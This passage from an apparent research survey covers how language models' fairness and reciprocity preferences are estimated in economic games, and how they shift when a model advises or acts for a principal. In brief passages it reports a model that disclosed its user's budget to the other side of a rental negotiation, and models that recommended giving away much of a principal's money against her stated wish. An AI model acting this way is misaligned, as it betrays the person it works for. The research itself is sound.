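The training moved the moral copy's κ most of the way to its target, but β remained substantial in both copies. The selfish copy never repaid cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, the game it had practised, yet it split the money in 55 percent of its answers as second mover in the trust games. It also rejected every ultimatum offer of 15 points, although rejecting left it with only 10. The copies of Llama that Buchanan and Foster trained came much closer to their targets, but they were tested on the same kind of choice they were trained on.

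Some of the gap may come from the estimation. If a player expects others to act as she does, her expected payoff equals what she would get if everyone used her strategy. Her choices then reveal little about κ. Lu and colleagues suggest this as one reason the selfish copy's κ rose when it should have fallen.

### What models expect second movers to return

Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, tried to recover a model's prior for how much second movers return. They showed the model five simulated exchanges and asked what fraction of the money the next second mover would return. They then used its answer to simulate five new exchanges, showed it those and asked again, and so on for 30 rounds. Over the rounds, the influence of the first exchanges fades and the model's prior takes over. They ran 270 of these chains for each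 of 20 models.

A selfish first mover gains by sending money if she expects the second mover to return more than a third of the tripled amount. At the pooled human average of 37 percent, each dollar sent brings back about $1.12. Of the 20 models, GPT-4.1 had the prior closest to the human distribution, while GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast expected lower returns than people make. A selfish, risk-neutral player would send nothing if she expected 30 percent back and everything if she expected 37 percent, so two players can send different amounts because of their beliefs alone, even if they care equally little about others.

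The prompt told the model to imagine that it was a researcher predicting what a player would do. Yan and colleagues therefore checked whether the prior also predicts how much GPT-4.1 returns when it plays second mover itself. They used Bayes' rule to combine the prior with one example exchange. The human prior is equivalent to having seen second movers receive about $17 in total and return $6.3 of it. If the player in the example receives $9 and returns nothing, the predicted share returned falls to 6.3/26, or 24 percent. If the player returns all $9, it rises to 15.3/26, or 59 percent.

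| Prior | Correlation with GPT-4.1's returns | Typical error (share of the money) |
|---|---|---|
| Every fraction equally likely | 0.79 | 0.16 |
| Human | 0.82 | 0.13 |
| GPT-4.1's own, from the chains | 0.82 | 0.12 |

GPT-4.1's own prior predicts its returns only slightly better than the human prior does. Even the flat prior predicts them well. It carries only as much weight as two dollars of experience, so its prediction stays close to the share returned in the example. GPT-4.1 may therefore have been copying what it had just seen someone else do, which would be closer to following a norm than to repaying a kindness.

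### Do models respond to a partner's moves?

A player who reciprocates should change his behavior when his partner changes hers. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (Ou, Eikmans and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the web versions of ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard between November 2023 and January 2024. In a single round, all three sent about half of their points, as people did. They returned 23 to 32 percent of what they had, while people returned 17 percent. In another version, the same partners played six rounds. The table shows the increase in the share a player gave, in percentage points, after the partner's share rose by 10.

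| | First mover, after a higher return | Second mover, after a higher transfer |
|---|---|---|
| People | 14.3 | 3.2 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Claude | −2.3 | 1.0 |
| Bard | −0.5 | 0.3 |

The models' small responses were also unstable. When Ou and colleagues added a die roll that could end the game early, Bard's response as second mover fell from 0.3 to −1.5, while ChatGPT-4's rose to 1.1. Telling the models to play as selfish or unselfish players changed the amounts at least twice as much as switching models.

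Even the human second movers' response is not a clean measure of γ, because a preference for equal payoffs would produce a similar response. Both players start each round with 12 points, so a second mover who wants equal payoffs returns 8 of his 24 points after a transfer of 4, and 24 of his 48 points after a transfer of 12. The share he returns rises from 33 to 50 percent as the share the first mover sends rises from 33 to 100 percent. Without any reciprocity, he returns 2.5 percentage points more for every 10 more that the first mover sends, close to the human figure of 3.2.

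The models also never responded to anyone else's moves, because in each request a model played both sides of five six-round games. The human figures come from 82 women who played real partners.

Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) did have separate agents respond to each other in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, but the task was quite different. Two players each choose one of nine locations. Farther locations offer larger rewards but a greater risk of capture by a predator. The pair goes to the midpoint between their choices and shares the result equally. The agents were 800 copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a persona that made it cautious, neutral or bold about risk.

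Both agents and people moved towards their partners' choices. But the fitted weight on the partner's outcome averaged 0.21 for agents and 0.34 for people, and it was zero or negative for 42 percent of agents. People also adjusted their choices when their partner had just moved towards them. The agents' response was about a tenth as large, too small to distinguish from zero.

These figures are not estimates of β or γ, because the partners share every reward and loss. Neither can give up money to help the other, so reciprocity here means meeting a partner halfway. Okada and colleagues also point out that the personas may have made the agents more rigid than people. Still, agents can match human averages without adjusting their behavior the way people do. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) reports a similar gap in repeated social dilemmas on networks. The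 model reproduced the early fall and later levelling off of cooperation in human groups, but its individual decision rules differed from people's.

### The missing estimates of γ and δ

In *Do LLM Agents Exhibit Social Behavior?*, Leng and Yuan (2023) found more signs of reciprocity in eight GPT, LLaMA and Mistral models, which they tested in dictator games and related tasks. Most of the models' choices were consistent with direct reciprocity, in which a player repays someone who has helped him, and with indirect reciprocity, in which a player's reputation affects how others treat him. Leng and Yuan also coded the reasons the models wrote before choosing. Models were more likely to choose generously when they mentioned altruism or fairness, and less likely when they mentioned self-interest. These patterns suggest which way kindness moves choices, but they don't measure how much the weight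 changes.

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of γ or δ for a language model. The choices in Bruhin and colleagues' experiment would be easy to give to one because each has only two options, and for some models a researcher could read the probability of each option directly. But a model might react merely to the extra text in the reciprocity games, which, unlike the dictator games, describe a move by the other player and a third allocation. The researcher would therefore need a control, such as a version in which a die roll rules out the third allocation. She could then count as reciprocity only the further change in the model's choices when the other player chooses to rule it out.

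## How to compare playing for oneself with playing for a principal

Most of the estimates so far come from models playing for themselves. To learn whether a model treats the other player differently when it acts for a principal, researchers must estimate the same parameters under both kinds of prompt and compare them. This is difficult because the model receives no money in either case.

### What "for itself" can mean

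People who play for themselves keep whatever they don't give away, which affects what researchers can learn from their choices. In *I Choose For You*, Agranov, Echenique and Saito (2026) had participants choose risky or delayed payments for another person, sometimes for free and sometimes with their own money at stake. The costly choices identified selfish participants whom the free choices often missed, and even unselfish participants chose differently when they had to pay. The experiment was about risk and patience, not fairness, but its free choices are the only kind a language model makes. A person who switches from playing for herself to playing for someone else no longer gives up her own money to be generous, whereas for a model the switch changes only the description of the game.

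There are at least three ways to interpret the choices a model makes when it plays for itself. One is that training may have given it a lasting disposition to divide money in certain ways. In that case "preference" has its usual economic meaning, a pattern in past choices that predicts new ones, and α and β describe the model. Cook and colleagues found some support for this when they gave eight models the personas of 60 fictional people. The personas explained about two thirds of the variation in Gemma 3's dictator gifts, but no more than 6 percent for any other model. When Mistral Small 3.1 played an accountant called Kathleen, it still offered 45 percent and justified the offer with her professional values.

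The model may instead be playing a role. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Phelps and Russell found that models donated different amounts in the dictator game depending on whether prompts made them cooperative, altruistic, competitive or selfish. A bare prompt may also evoke a character, perhaps a polite assistant or a student in an economics experiment. If so, "the model's own β" is the β of the character it plays by default.

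A third possibility is that the model predicts what a person would do. *General Social Agents* (2025) uses models this way on purpose, fitting simulated agents to human answers in six of Charness and Rabin's dictator games. When Cook and colleagues pressed Phi 4 on why it had not maximised its payoff, it replied that its choice was closer to human behavior. If the answers are predictions, a fitted preference is a belief about other people, and a β of 0.6 means that the model overestimates how generous the average person is, rather than that it is generous itself. GPT-4o's answers in the previous section don't fit this explanation well, because it repaid cooperation far more often than it predicted others would.

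Asking the model whether its choices reflect a lasting disposition, a character or a prediction gives only a stated preference. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) uses economists' distinction between stated preferences and those revealed in choices, which often differ in people. A researcher can fit α and β to the choices in all three cases, but a lasting disposition should persist when the model's role changes, while a character or a prediction may not.

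The term "self-play" can also mislead, because *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) uses it for negotiations in which the same model plays both sides, each acting for a firm. Here, the self frame means only that the prompt makes the model the player and mentions no principal.

### The delegate's utility function

When a model acts for a principal, neither payoff belongs to it. The researcher therefore replaces "own" and "other" in Fehr and Schmidt's formula with the principal's payoff, P, and the counterparty's payoff, C:

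U = P − α · max(C − P, 0) − β · max(P − C, 0)

Here β measures how much the model dislikes its principal being ahead, and α how much it dislikes its principal being behind.

In the bicycle sale from the first section, the seller and the buyer each gain $50 at a price of $150. At $180, the seller gains $80 and the buyer gains $20. If the seller's agent has β = 0.6, it values the higher price at 80 − 0.6 × 60 = 44, less than the 50 from an even split, so it accepts $150 and she gains $30 less. With β = 0.4, it values the higher price at 56, so it insists on $180.

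### Four hypotheses about the parameters

The simplest hypothesis is that the model keeps its own α and β when it plays for a principal. Buchanan and Foster argue that a principal can't specify her preferences for every decision in advance, so a model uses a default when the instructions leave a choice open. The default may even override what the user wants. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* cites a shopping experiment by Phelps and Ranson in which a model's earlier alignment training could have this effect.

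The model may instead maximize only the principal's payoff, which makes α and β both zero. Or it may apply the preferences it attributes to the principal. In that case, β should be near the human estimate of 0.33 if the model treats the principal as an average person, and near zero if it treats the principal as a hard-nosed business owner.

Finally, the model may weigh both people impartially. An impartial model gives the poorer person the same weight whether that person is its principal or the counterparty. In the formula, the counterparty's weight is β when the counterparty is poorer, and the principal's weight is 1 + α when the principal is poorer. Impartiality therefore requires

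β = 1 + α

A model that cares only about the total payoff has β = 1/2 and α = −1/2. One that cares only about the worse-off person has β = 1 and α = 0. A researcher who imposes Fehr and Schmidt's assumptions (α of at least zero and β below 1) can't find any model to be impartial. Cook and colleagues forced α to be positive by estimating its logarithm, and under that constraint an impartial model would need a β above 1.

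A single change in β can't decide between the hypotheses. Suppose that β is 0.6 in the self frame.

| β in the delegate frame | Possible explanations |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | The model carries over its own preferences, expects the principal to share them, or is impartial in both frames (with α = −0.4) |
| 0.33 | The model expects an average principal, or serves only the principal's payoff in some answers and uses its own preferences in others |
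| 0 | The model serves only the principal's payoff, or expects a selfish principal |

### Prompts that can separate the hypotheses

The researcher needs at least three versions of the same game. In the self frame, the model is Player A. In the advisor frame, the model recommends a choice and Player A decides. In the delegate frame, the model decides for Player A, who receives the payoff. Comparing the advisor and delegate frames shows whether it matters who makes the final decision.

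She can then change the delegate prompt in ways that affect some hypotheses but not others.

| Change to the delegate prompt | Own preferences carried over | Principal's payoff alone | Principal's expected preferences | Impartial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal wants the most money | No change | No change | β moves to 0 | No change |
| Principal wants a fair split | No change | No change | β moves above 1/2 | No change |
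| Principal has a name and a short description | No change | No change | May change | No change |
| Model acts for the other player | Same weights, applied to the new side | Same weights, applied to the new side | Weights depend on the new principal | Same allocation chosen |
| Model divides the money but acts for nobody | May change | Must change | May change | Same allocation chosen |

The most direct test of impartiality is to switch which person the model acts for. Suppose one option gives A $70 and B $40, and the other gives A $45 and B $50. A model that maximizes only its principal's payoff picks the first option when it acts for A and the second when it acts for B. An impartial model picks the same option both times, the first if it maximizes the total payoff and the second if it puts the most weight on the worse-off person's payoff.

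A model's response to a stated wish for fairness can still be ambiguous. A model that serves only the principal's payoff by default may obey the wish as an order. It would then behave like a model that tries to match its principal's preferences and assumes she is selfish until told otherwise. The difference between the two models hardly matters if the researcher wants to know how the model behaves once it knows what the principal wants.

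The model may also fail to act on a stated wish. Abels and colleagues gave models personas with 24 different profiles of priorities. The weights they fitted to the models' choices broadly followed the profiles, but varied between models and games. A prompt that asks for fairness therefore doesn't set β to a known value, and the researcher has to estimate it.

A researcher should vary the principal's stated objective separately from the frame, meaning the role the model is given. In Cook and colleagues' advisor prompt, the model helps Player A and is told that "Player A's objective is to get the highest possible number of points." The two prompts that make the model a player lack this sentence. If the model offers less as an advisor, the cause could be either the role or the stated objective. Adding the sentence to half of the prompts in every frame would separate the two effects.

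One wording per frame is also too few, since small changes in phrasing sometimes change a model's answers. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) combines several system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a user's message, with several neutral rewordings of each dictator task. The researcher could do the same. With ten wordings per frame, for example, she could resample wordings as well as answers in the bootstrap, so that her standard errors include the effect of phrasing.

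### Estimating the shift

The researcher fits the answers from both frames together and lets each parameter equal a baseline plus a shift. Let D be 0 in the self frame and 1 in the delegate frame:

α = α₀ + Δα · D

β = β₀ + Δβ · D

ln λ = ln λ₀ + Δλ · D

The logarithm keeps the choice noise positive. Each further condition, such as the advisor frame or a stated wish, gets its own set of shifts.

The researcher can now test the hypotheses as restrictions on the parameters. If the model carries over its own preferences, Δα and Δβ are both zero. If it serves only the principal's payoff, Δα = −α₀ and Δβ = −β₀. If it is impartial, β₀ + Δβ = 1 + α₀ + Δα. To test whether it applies the preferences it expects the principal to have, the researcher needs a separate measure of those expectations, such as the model's predictions of what the same principal would choose if she were playing.

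Leaving out the equation for λ can make β appear to shift between frames when it hasn't. Suppose β is 0.4 in both frames, but the delegate prompt makes the model's answers noisier, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.2. While the principal is ahead, the slope we can estimate from the data is [β(1 + m) − 1]/λ, where m is the value to the counterparty of each unit given.

| | Slope in self frame | Slope in delegate frame | β in delegate frame if λ stays at 0.1 |
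|---|---|---|---|
| m = 1 | −2 | −1 | 0.45 |
| m = 3 | +6 | +3 | 0.325 |

A researcher who assumed a constant λ would report that delegation made the model more generous if she used only the first price, and less generous if she used only the second. If she lets λ vary and uses both prices, she recovers β = 0.4 and λ = 0.2 in the delegate frame and finds no shift in β. This works only if she varies the price in both frames, because ordinary dictator gifts do not determine λ in either one.

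There is some reason to expect λ to change. Buchanan and Foster assume that one constant scale links utility to a model's scores across prompts. But they found that context could change how strongly a model preferred one option to another, though its ranking of them stayed fairly stable. A longer prompt about a principal could have the same effect.

The estimate of the shift in β is less precise than the estimate of β in either frame. For a player with β = 0.4 and λ = 0.1, we found earlier that 100 answers at each of two prices give a standard error of about 0.02 for β. With that many answers in each frame, the standard error of the shift is about 0.03, so a shift smaller than 0.06 would be hard to distinguish from zero.

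### Why gifts and parameters can move differently

Comparing average gifts in the two frames can mislead about how much β changes, though it would be simpler. Without noise, the gift under the linear formula changes only when β crosses 1/2. If β falls from 0.55 to 0.45 when the model becomes a delegate, the predicted gift out of $10 falls from $5 to nothing. If β falls three times as much, from 0.9 to 0.6, the gift stays at $5.

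Noise makes the threshold less sharp. The next table shows the average gift when α = 0.5 for a model that can give nothing, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the pot.

| Change in β | No noise | λ = 0.02 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 to 0.45 | 50% to 0% | 42% to 8% | 29% to 21% |
| 0.9 to 0.6 | 50% to 50% | 50% to 48% | 46% to 33% |

The larger change in β has the larger effect on the gift at λ = 0.1, but almost no effect at λ = 0.02. So a large drop in gifts under delegation may come from a tiny change in β if the model was nearly indifferent, and β may change a lot while gifts stay the same.

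A different price of giving would reveal the hidden change in β. Suppose each dollar given is worth only 50 cents to the counterparty. A model with β = 0.9 still gives until the payoffs are equal, which means giving $6.67 out of $10 and leaving each side with $3.33, while a model with β = 0.6 gives nothing.

### Who the user is

In their first-person prompt, Cook and colleagues tell the model that the pot "must be divided between us" and ask how much "to offer to me". The recipient is therefore the user, whom the model has been trained to help. Cook and colleagues warn that models may give answers that please the user at the expense of their own payoff. Generosity under this prompt may therefore be deference to the user rather than concern for another player.

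The problem gets worse when the researcher compares frames, because the user is often the recipient in one frame and the principal in the other. A user who asks a model to act for her is the principal, so pleasing her means giving less to the counterparty. Suppose that a model's β is 0.45 when the user is neither player, and that the model shifts 0.15 of weight to the user whenever she is one of the players. Its β is then 0.60 when the user is the recipient and 0.30 when she is the principal. The researcher would measure a fall of 0.30 even though switching from playing for itself to playing for someone else has no effect of its own on the model's β.

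Deference to the user alone can't explain Cook and colleagues' data. Llama 4 Maverick offered about 18 percentage points more of the pot when the recipient was the user than when it was "Player B", but Mistral Small 3.1 offered the user about 28 points less. The two prompts also differ in other ways, as only the Player B prompt calls the task a bargaining game, so neither figure isolates the effect of deference.

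The researcher can vary who the user is separately from whether the model plays for itself or for a principal. When the model plays for itself, the user can be the recipient or an outsider. When it plays for a principal, the user can be the principal, the counterparty or an outsider. The researcher can then estimate one shift for delegation and another for favouring the user.

Real agents face the same ambiguity when they talk directly to the counterparty. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) points out that existing agent benchmarks merge the principal and the conversation partner into a single user, so they can't show whether a model stays loyal to one person while helping another. In a rental negotiation described in *Loyal Agents* (2026), GPT-5.5 disclosed its user's budget and lease constraints to the other side. A landlord who knows the tenant's budget can charge more, even if the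 agent never makes an explicit gift.

### What a good delegate's parameters should be

Whether a measured shift means the model has become a better agent depends on what an agent owes the people on each side, and there are good arguments for three different standards.

**The principal's payoff.** *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that the legal duty of loyalty gives the principal all benefits of an agent's actions. A developer that builds its own idea of harmlessness into an agent, to the user's detriment, would fall short of what the law requires of a human agent. The paper makes an exception for actions that break the law. Liang and Xu likewise judge negotiating models by whether they advance their principals' economic interests, not by whether they bargain like people. In practice, too, a seller who receives too much can give some back, but she can't recover money her agent gave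 away.

In the dictator game, this standard requires α = β = 0, but in other games a selfish principal may do better with a delegate that has different weights. An ultimatum responder with α = 1 rejects any offer below a third of the pot. A proposer who knows this has to offer at least a third, but he could offer a responder with α = 0 almost nothing. Liang and Xu found a similar gap between a firm's interests and the best instructions for its agent in supply-chain negotiations. The firm could tell its agent to act more or less patiently than the firm's real cost of delay justified, and the best setting varied by model and by whether the firm was buying or selling.

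One standard for an agent playing for a principal is the principal's own sense of fairness. A landlord may want to charge a reliable tenant less than the market would bear. If so, an agent that negotiates the highest possible rent replaces her preferences with its own idea of her interests. Under this standard, the agent's α and β should equal hers, which are zero if she is selfish. People differ so much that the average is a poor guess at her values, but the agent can ask her. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that bargain for a simulated principal, sets one threshold for what the agent may accept alone and another for what requires the principal's approval. In 30 percent of the situations, the principal tightens these limits during the negotiation.

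**Limits owed to the counterparty.** The buyer of the bicycle never agreed to deal with a machine, and the same model may bargain with millions of people like him. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) warns that repeated dealings with highly extractive agents could weaken human norms of fairness. It also warns that people who learn that models concede easily may bargain more aggressively.

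Most people's idea of what is appropriate seems to favour this standard. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* includes an experiment in which 1,153 people in the United Kingdom rated how appropriate it was for a dictator to split £10 in different ways. They rated the equal split highest whether a person chose it or left the choice to a model. But they rated every split that gave the recipient £7 or less, including the equal one, as less appropriate when the model chose. In the linear formula, an agent splits equally only if its β is above 1/2. The participants earned a bonus for guessing the most common rating, though, so their answers describe a shared norm and don't show how much of their own money they would each want an agent to give away.

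Some limits on an agent's behavior can't be written as a value of β. In its constitution for Claude models, written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith, Anthropic asks the models to be honest and act on good values. An agent can refuse to lie to a buyer and still hold out for the highest price he will pay, so its fitted β could be zero.

If the principal's wishes are known and lawful, her sense of fairness seems the best standard for dividing money, because it allows for both generous and selfish principals. If her wishes are unknown and the agent can't ask, there is a good case for a low β, since the principal can still share the money later. In either case, the agent should be honest and obey the law.

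## What changes when the model acts or advises for someone else

Nobody appears to have fitted the same utility function to a language model's choices when it plays for itself and when it plays for a named principal, so we have no published estimate of how α or β shifts between the two. We do have a comparison of the offers models make as player and as advisor, experiments on how people choose for others and what they expect of a delegate, and two markets in which agents bargained for real people.

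### The same game as player and as advisor

Cook and colleagues made this comparison using three wordings of the dictator prompt, and collected roughly 40 answers to each from every model. Two of the wordings describe the game identically and differ only at the end. One tells the model that it is Player A and asks what it chooses. The other asks it to help Player A decide, and reminds it that Player A wants as many points as possible. In both, the user is outside the game, though a user who asks for help on Player A's behalf is presumably on her side. In the third wording the user is the recipient, so the user's role changes as well as the model's.

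Cook and colleagues estimated the effect of the wording with a regression that also controls for the size of the pot, which hardly mattered, and for whether the prompt asked for reasons. The table gives the offers the regression predicts when the prompt doesn't ask for reasons. The last two columns show whether these offers imply a β above or below 1/2.

| Model | Offer as advisor | Offer as Player A | Difference in points | β as advisor | β as Player A |
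|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 5.7% | 51.2% | +45.5 | Below 1/2 | Above 1/2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.1% | 44.5% | +43.4 | Below 1/2 | Above 1/2 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.8% | 43.7% | +42.9 | Below 1/2 | Above 1/2 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 29.8% | 44.3% | +14.5 | Unclear | Above 1/2 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 34.5% | 46.6% | +12.1 | Unclear | Above 1/2 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 43.6% | 48.6% | +5.0 | Above 1/2 | Above 1/2 |
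| OLMo 2 | 53.3% | 54.0% | +0.7 | Above 1/2 | Above 1/2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.5% | 1.5% | 0 | Below 1/2 | Below 1/2 |
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0 | Below 1/2 | Below 1/2 |
| Phi 4 | 52.3% | 44.9% | −7.4 | Above 1/2 | Above 1/2 |

Seven of the ten models offered more as Player A than they recommended as advisor, although OLMo 2's difference is smaller than its standard error. Only Phi 4 offered less. The standard errors are about one or two points, so chance can't explain the large differences. For Mistral Small 3.1 and Llama 4 Scout, the regression explains about 89 percent of the variation in offers, and nearly all of that comes from the wording.

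In the pie game, where an equal split is both fair and selfish, changing the wording shifted the results of the eight models that played it by at most about four points. So the role seems to matter mainly when fairness costs Player A money, as it would if the wording affected how much weight the model puts on the recipient.

We can't attribute the whole difference to the role, because only the advisor prompt states an objective. OLMo 2, Phi 4 and Mistral v0.3 did not adjust, even though they were told that Player A wanted the most points. They still recommended giving away about half, which was bad advice by her own standard. With a pot of $100, following Phi 4's advice would cost Player A about $52. These models may have prioritized their own standard of fairness over her stated wish. They may also have misunderstood the game, since Phi 4 sometimes reasoned as if a refusal would cost the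 dictator money.

Schmidt, Bonati and colleagues also studied advice in an older paper, from 2024, that Cook and colleagues cite. According to its title, GPT-3.5's altruistic advice "is sensitive to reciprocal concerns but not to strategic risk". If so, GPT-3.5 can recommend a generous offer without accounting for the risk that the other player rejects a smaller one.

Cook and colleagues never gave a model the authority to divide another person's money, so none of this tests how a model acts as a delegate. Player A can ignore an advisor, and a model might recommend a tough opening position that it would not impose if its answer were final.

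### What the offers imply for β

Under Fehr and Schmidt's linear formula, a dictator gives half if β is above 1/2 and nothing if it is below. An average offer near half is not enough to show that β is above 1/2, because a model that chose at random would also average half. But assuming 40 answers per wording and the same spread in each, the standard errors imply that most models' offers typically varied by only 4 to 9 points around the average for each wording, compared with about 30 points for random choices.

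β is therefore below 1/2 when Mistral Small 3.1, Mistral Small 3.2 and Llama 4 Scout advise, and above 1/2 when they play as Player A. The formula fails for the two Phi 4 reasoning models. It can produce an average offer of 30 percent only by mixing many different offers, which would vary by about 17 points. Phi 4 Reasoning's offers varied by about 8 points, so it probably recommended something near 30 percent much of the time, and no β makes that the best choice.

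Mistral Small 3.1's average offers determine only the ratio (2β − 1)/λ, so they are not enough to determine the size of the change in β. If the model chooses in steps of a tenth and never gives more than half, the ratio is about −26 as advisor and +9.3 as Player A. The table shows what these ratios imply for β at three levels of choice noise, assuming the noise is the same in both roles.

| λ | β as advisor | β as Player A | Shift |
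|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.487 | 0.505 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| 0.038 | 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.67 |

All three rows predict the same average offers. In the first, Mistral Small 3.1 is nearly indifferent between giving and keeping, so a very small influence changes its choice. In the last, the weight it puts on its lead rises from almost nothing to a large amount. The difference matters to a developer because a sentence in the prompt should easily steer the model if the first row is right, but may not if the last one is. Repeating both wordings at a second price of giving would show which row is right.

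### Advice to the person who pays

Cook and colleagues also disguised the dictator game as other decisions, and in some of these prompts the user asks for advice without stating an objective. In one, the user has come home from Japan with leftover yen and asks what discount to offer an acquaintance who wants to buy them. If the acquaintance declines, the user can still exchange the yen elsewhere at full value, so any discount is a gift. The user is clearly the principal here and pays for any discount the model recommends.

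| Model | Advising Player A, who wants the most points | Advising the user on the yen |
|---|---|---|
| Phi 4 | 52.3% | 53.1% |
| OLMo 2 | 53.3% | 38.5% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 29.8% | 16.3% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 34.5% | 12.6% |
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% |

Phi 4's average advice was to sell $100 worth of yen to an acquaintance for about $47. Few people would want that advice from a friend, let alone from a paid agent. Phi 4 may have misread the discount as the price, which would give a similar number near one half. OLMo 2's recommended discount fell by 21 points when it was prompted to give reasons, so its first answer was not well considered either.

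The two Phi 4 reasoning models recommended smaller gifts when advising the user than when advising Player A, though nobody had told them that the user wanted money. So a model can recommend low offers without being given an explicit objective. But we can't tell whether these models were being loyal to the user or simply treating a currency sale as business.

In a second version, the buyer is the user's best friend instead of an acquaintance. If a model tried to apply its principal's preferences, we would expect it to suggest a larger discount for the friend. None of the five models measurably did so. The differences were all within about two points, with standard errors of two to five. This is weak evidence against the hypothesis that these models infer what their principal would want, and the paper has no other evidence on it.

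Gemma 3 offered nothing in all three wordings of the ordinary game but was more generous when the game was disguised as a decision about rent. In the disguised game, a landlord can reduce a tenant's rent but loses nothing by refusing. Cook and colleagues asked the model to help the landlord in one version and had a tenant ask what reduction to expect in the other. Gemma 3's answers averaged 12 to 13 percent in both. So even a β that appears clearly below 1/2 in every role may reflect how Gemma 3 plays one particular game.

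### How people choose for others

People also behave differently when they act through an agent. In *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010), principals either shared money with a recipient themselves or hired agents to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing.

Mistral Small 3.1 shows a similar pattern, giving less when it advises someone than when it is the player, but probably for different reasons. A principal who hires a selfish agent gets the money without having to make the selfish choice herself, and an agent who wants to be hired has reason to make that choice for her. A language model answering a prompt has no such reason, although its developer may.

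Agranov and colleagues come closer to the missing study of language models, because they fitted the same utility function to people's choices about risk and delay for themselves and for another person. They had 300 American adults fill in 20 lists of choices online, and then left out 33 whose choices suggested that they were not paying attention. The fitted function says that a payment of x dollars in t days is worth

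δ^t · x^θ

A smaller θ means more aversion to risk, and a smaller δ means less patience. Participants chose between two outcomes for the other person in the free method, and between an outcome for that person and money for themselves in the costly method.

| Method | θ for self | θ for other | δ for self | δ for other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Free | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

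With θ = 0.62, a 50 percent chance of $20 is worth the same as a certain $6.54, and with θ = 0.55 it is worth $5.67. The differences between self and other are statistically significant under the costly method but not under the free one. Agranov and colleagues trust the costly method more, partly because its estimates better predicted answers to a question they had left out of the fit.

The costly estimates have a problem, however, because the fitted function has no separate weight for how much a participant cares about the other person. Suppose a participant values $18 for a stranger as much as $9 for herself, and has the same attitude to risk for both. If θ is 0.62 for her own money, the formula can match this only if θ is 0.47 for the stranger's. She would then appear more cautious with the stranger's money, when in fact she only cares less about the stranger.

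This may explain why the fitted parameters and the direct comparisons disagree. When Agranov and colleagues estimated parameters for each of 191 participants, 81 percent seemed more averse to risk for the other person. When they directly compared what each participant would pay for the other person's sure payment and for the other person's lottery, only 39 to 45 percent showed this pattern. It was still the most common pattern, and 24 to 28 percent showed the opposite.

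Both results call for caution when fitting a model's choices in two roles. If a formula has no parameter for something that changes between roles, the change will show up in the estimate of another parameter. The free method, the only one available for language models, showed no significant shift even in people.

### What people expect of a delegate

Whether a shift towards selfish offers is an improvement depends partly on what people want from a delegate. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* measured the social norm in two experiments. Participants rated each choice as very inappropriate, somewhat inappropriate, somewhat appropriate or very appropriate, coded as −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1, so adjacent answers differ by 0.67.

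In the British dictator experiment, half of the 1,153 participants judged a person's choices, and the other half judged the choices of a language model to which that person had delegated the decision.

| Given to the recipient out of £10 | Change in rating when a model decides |
|---|---|
| £0 | −0.10 |
| £2 | −0.17 |
| £4 | −0.21 |
| £5 | −0.20 |
| £6 | −0.12 |
| £7 | −0.10 |
| £8 | −0.06 (not significant) |
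| £10 | +0.07 (not significant) |

The effects are small, since the largest drop is less than a third of the distance between two neighboring answers. Ratings of the equal split fell almost as much as ratings of the slightly selfish one, even though participants still rated the equal split as the best choice. At least part of the drop therefore looks like discomfort with handing the decision to a machine at all, rather than only a wish for the machine to give more.

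In the second experiment, 1,505 Americans judged how appropriate it is to reject various offers in the ultimatum game. One group judged games between two people, a second judged games in which a language model made the offer for someone, and a third judged games in which a model responded for someone. The researchers expected people to consider rejection less appropriate from a model than from a person, but found no significant difference. In Fehr and Schmidt's terms, people accept a delegate with a positive α, one that gives up its principal's money to punish a low offer.

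Participants found it more appropriate to reject a generous offer when a model had made it than when a person had, by 0.12 for an offer of 6 out of 10 and 0.17 for an offer of everything. For offers below half, it made no significant difference whether a model or a person had made the offer. The researchers conclude that people don't want a model to be too generous with its principal's money. That is reasonable, but participants rated the rejections, not the offers. In the dictator experiment, where they did rate the gifts, they judged a gift of the whole £10 about the same whether a person or a model made it.

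The norm for models is also an even split, so Mistral Small 3.1, Mistral Small 3.2 and Llama 4 Scout follow it when they play as Player A but violate it when they advise.

The researchers also describe a utility function based on norms, which can handle the offers that inequity aversion could not. If the norm is an even split, a dictator who gives a share g below half gets

U = 1 − g − k(1/2 − g)²

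where k measures how strongly she wants to follow the norm. If k is at least 1, she does best by giving 1/2 − 1/(2k). Phi 4 Reasoning's 30 percent as advisor corresponds to a k of about 2.5, and its 44 percent as Player A to about 8.8. By this formula, the norm has a weaker hold on the model when it advises someone, and no dislike of inequality needs to change. These values are only an illustration. They ignore noise and treat an average as a typical offer, and an ordinary dictator game can't show whether norms or inequity aversion is the better explanation.

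### Agents that trade for real people

All the principals so far were imaginary or absent. For one week in Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude models bought and sold real belongings on behalf of employees in the company's San Francisco office. According to ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI‑agent marketplace*, 69 employees each had a $100 budget in gift cards. Claude first interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate.

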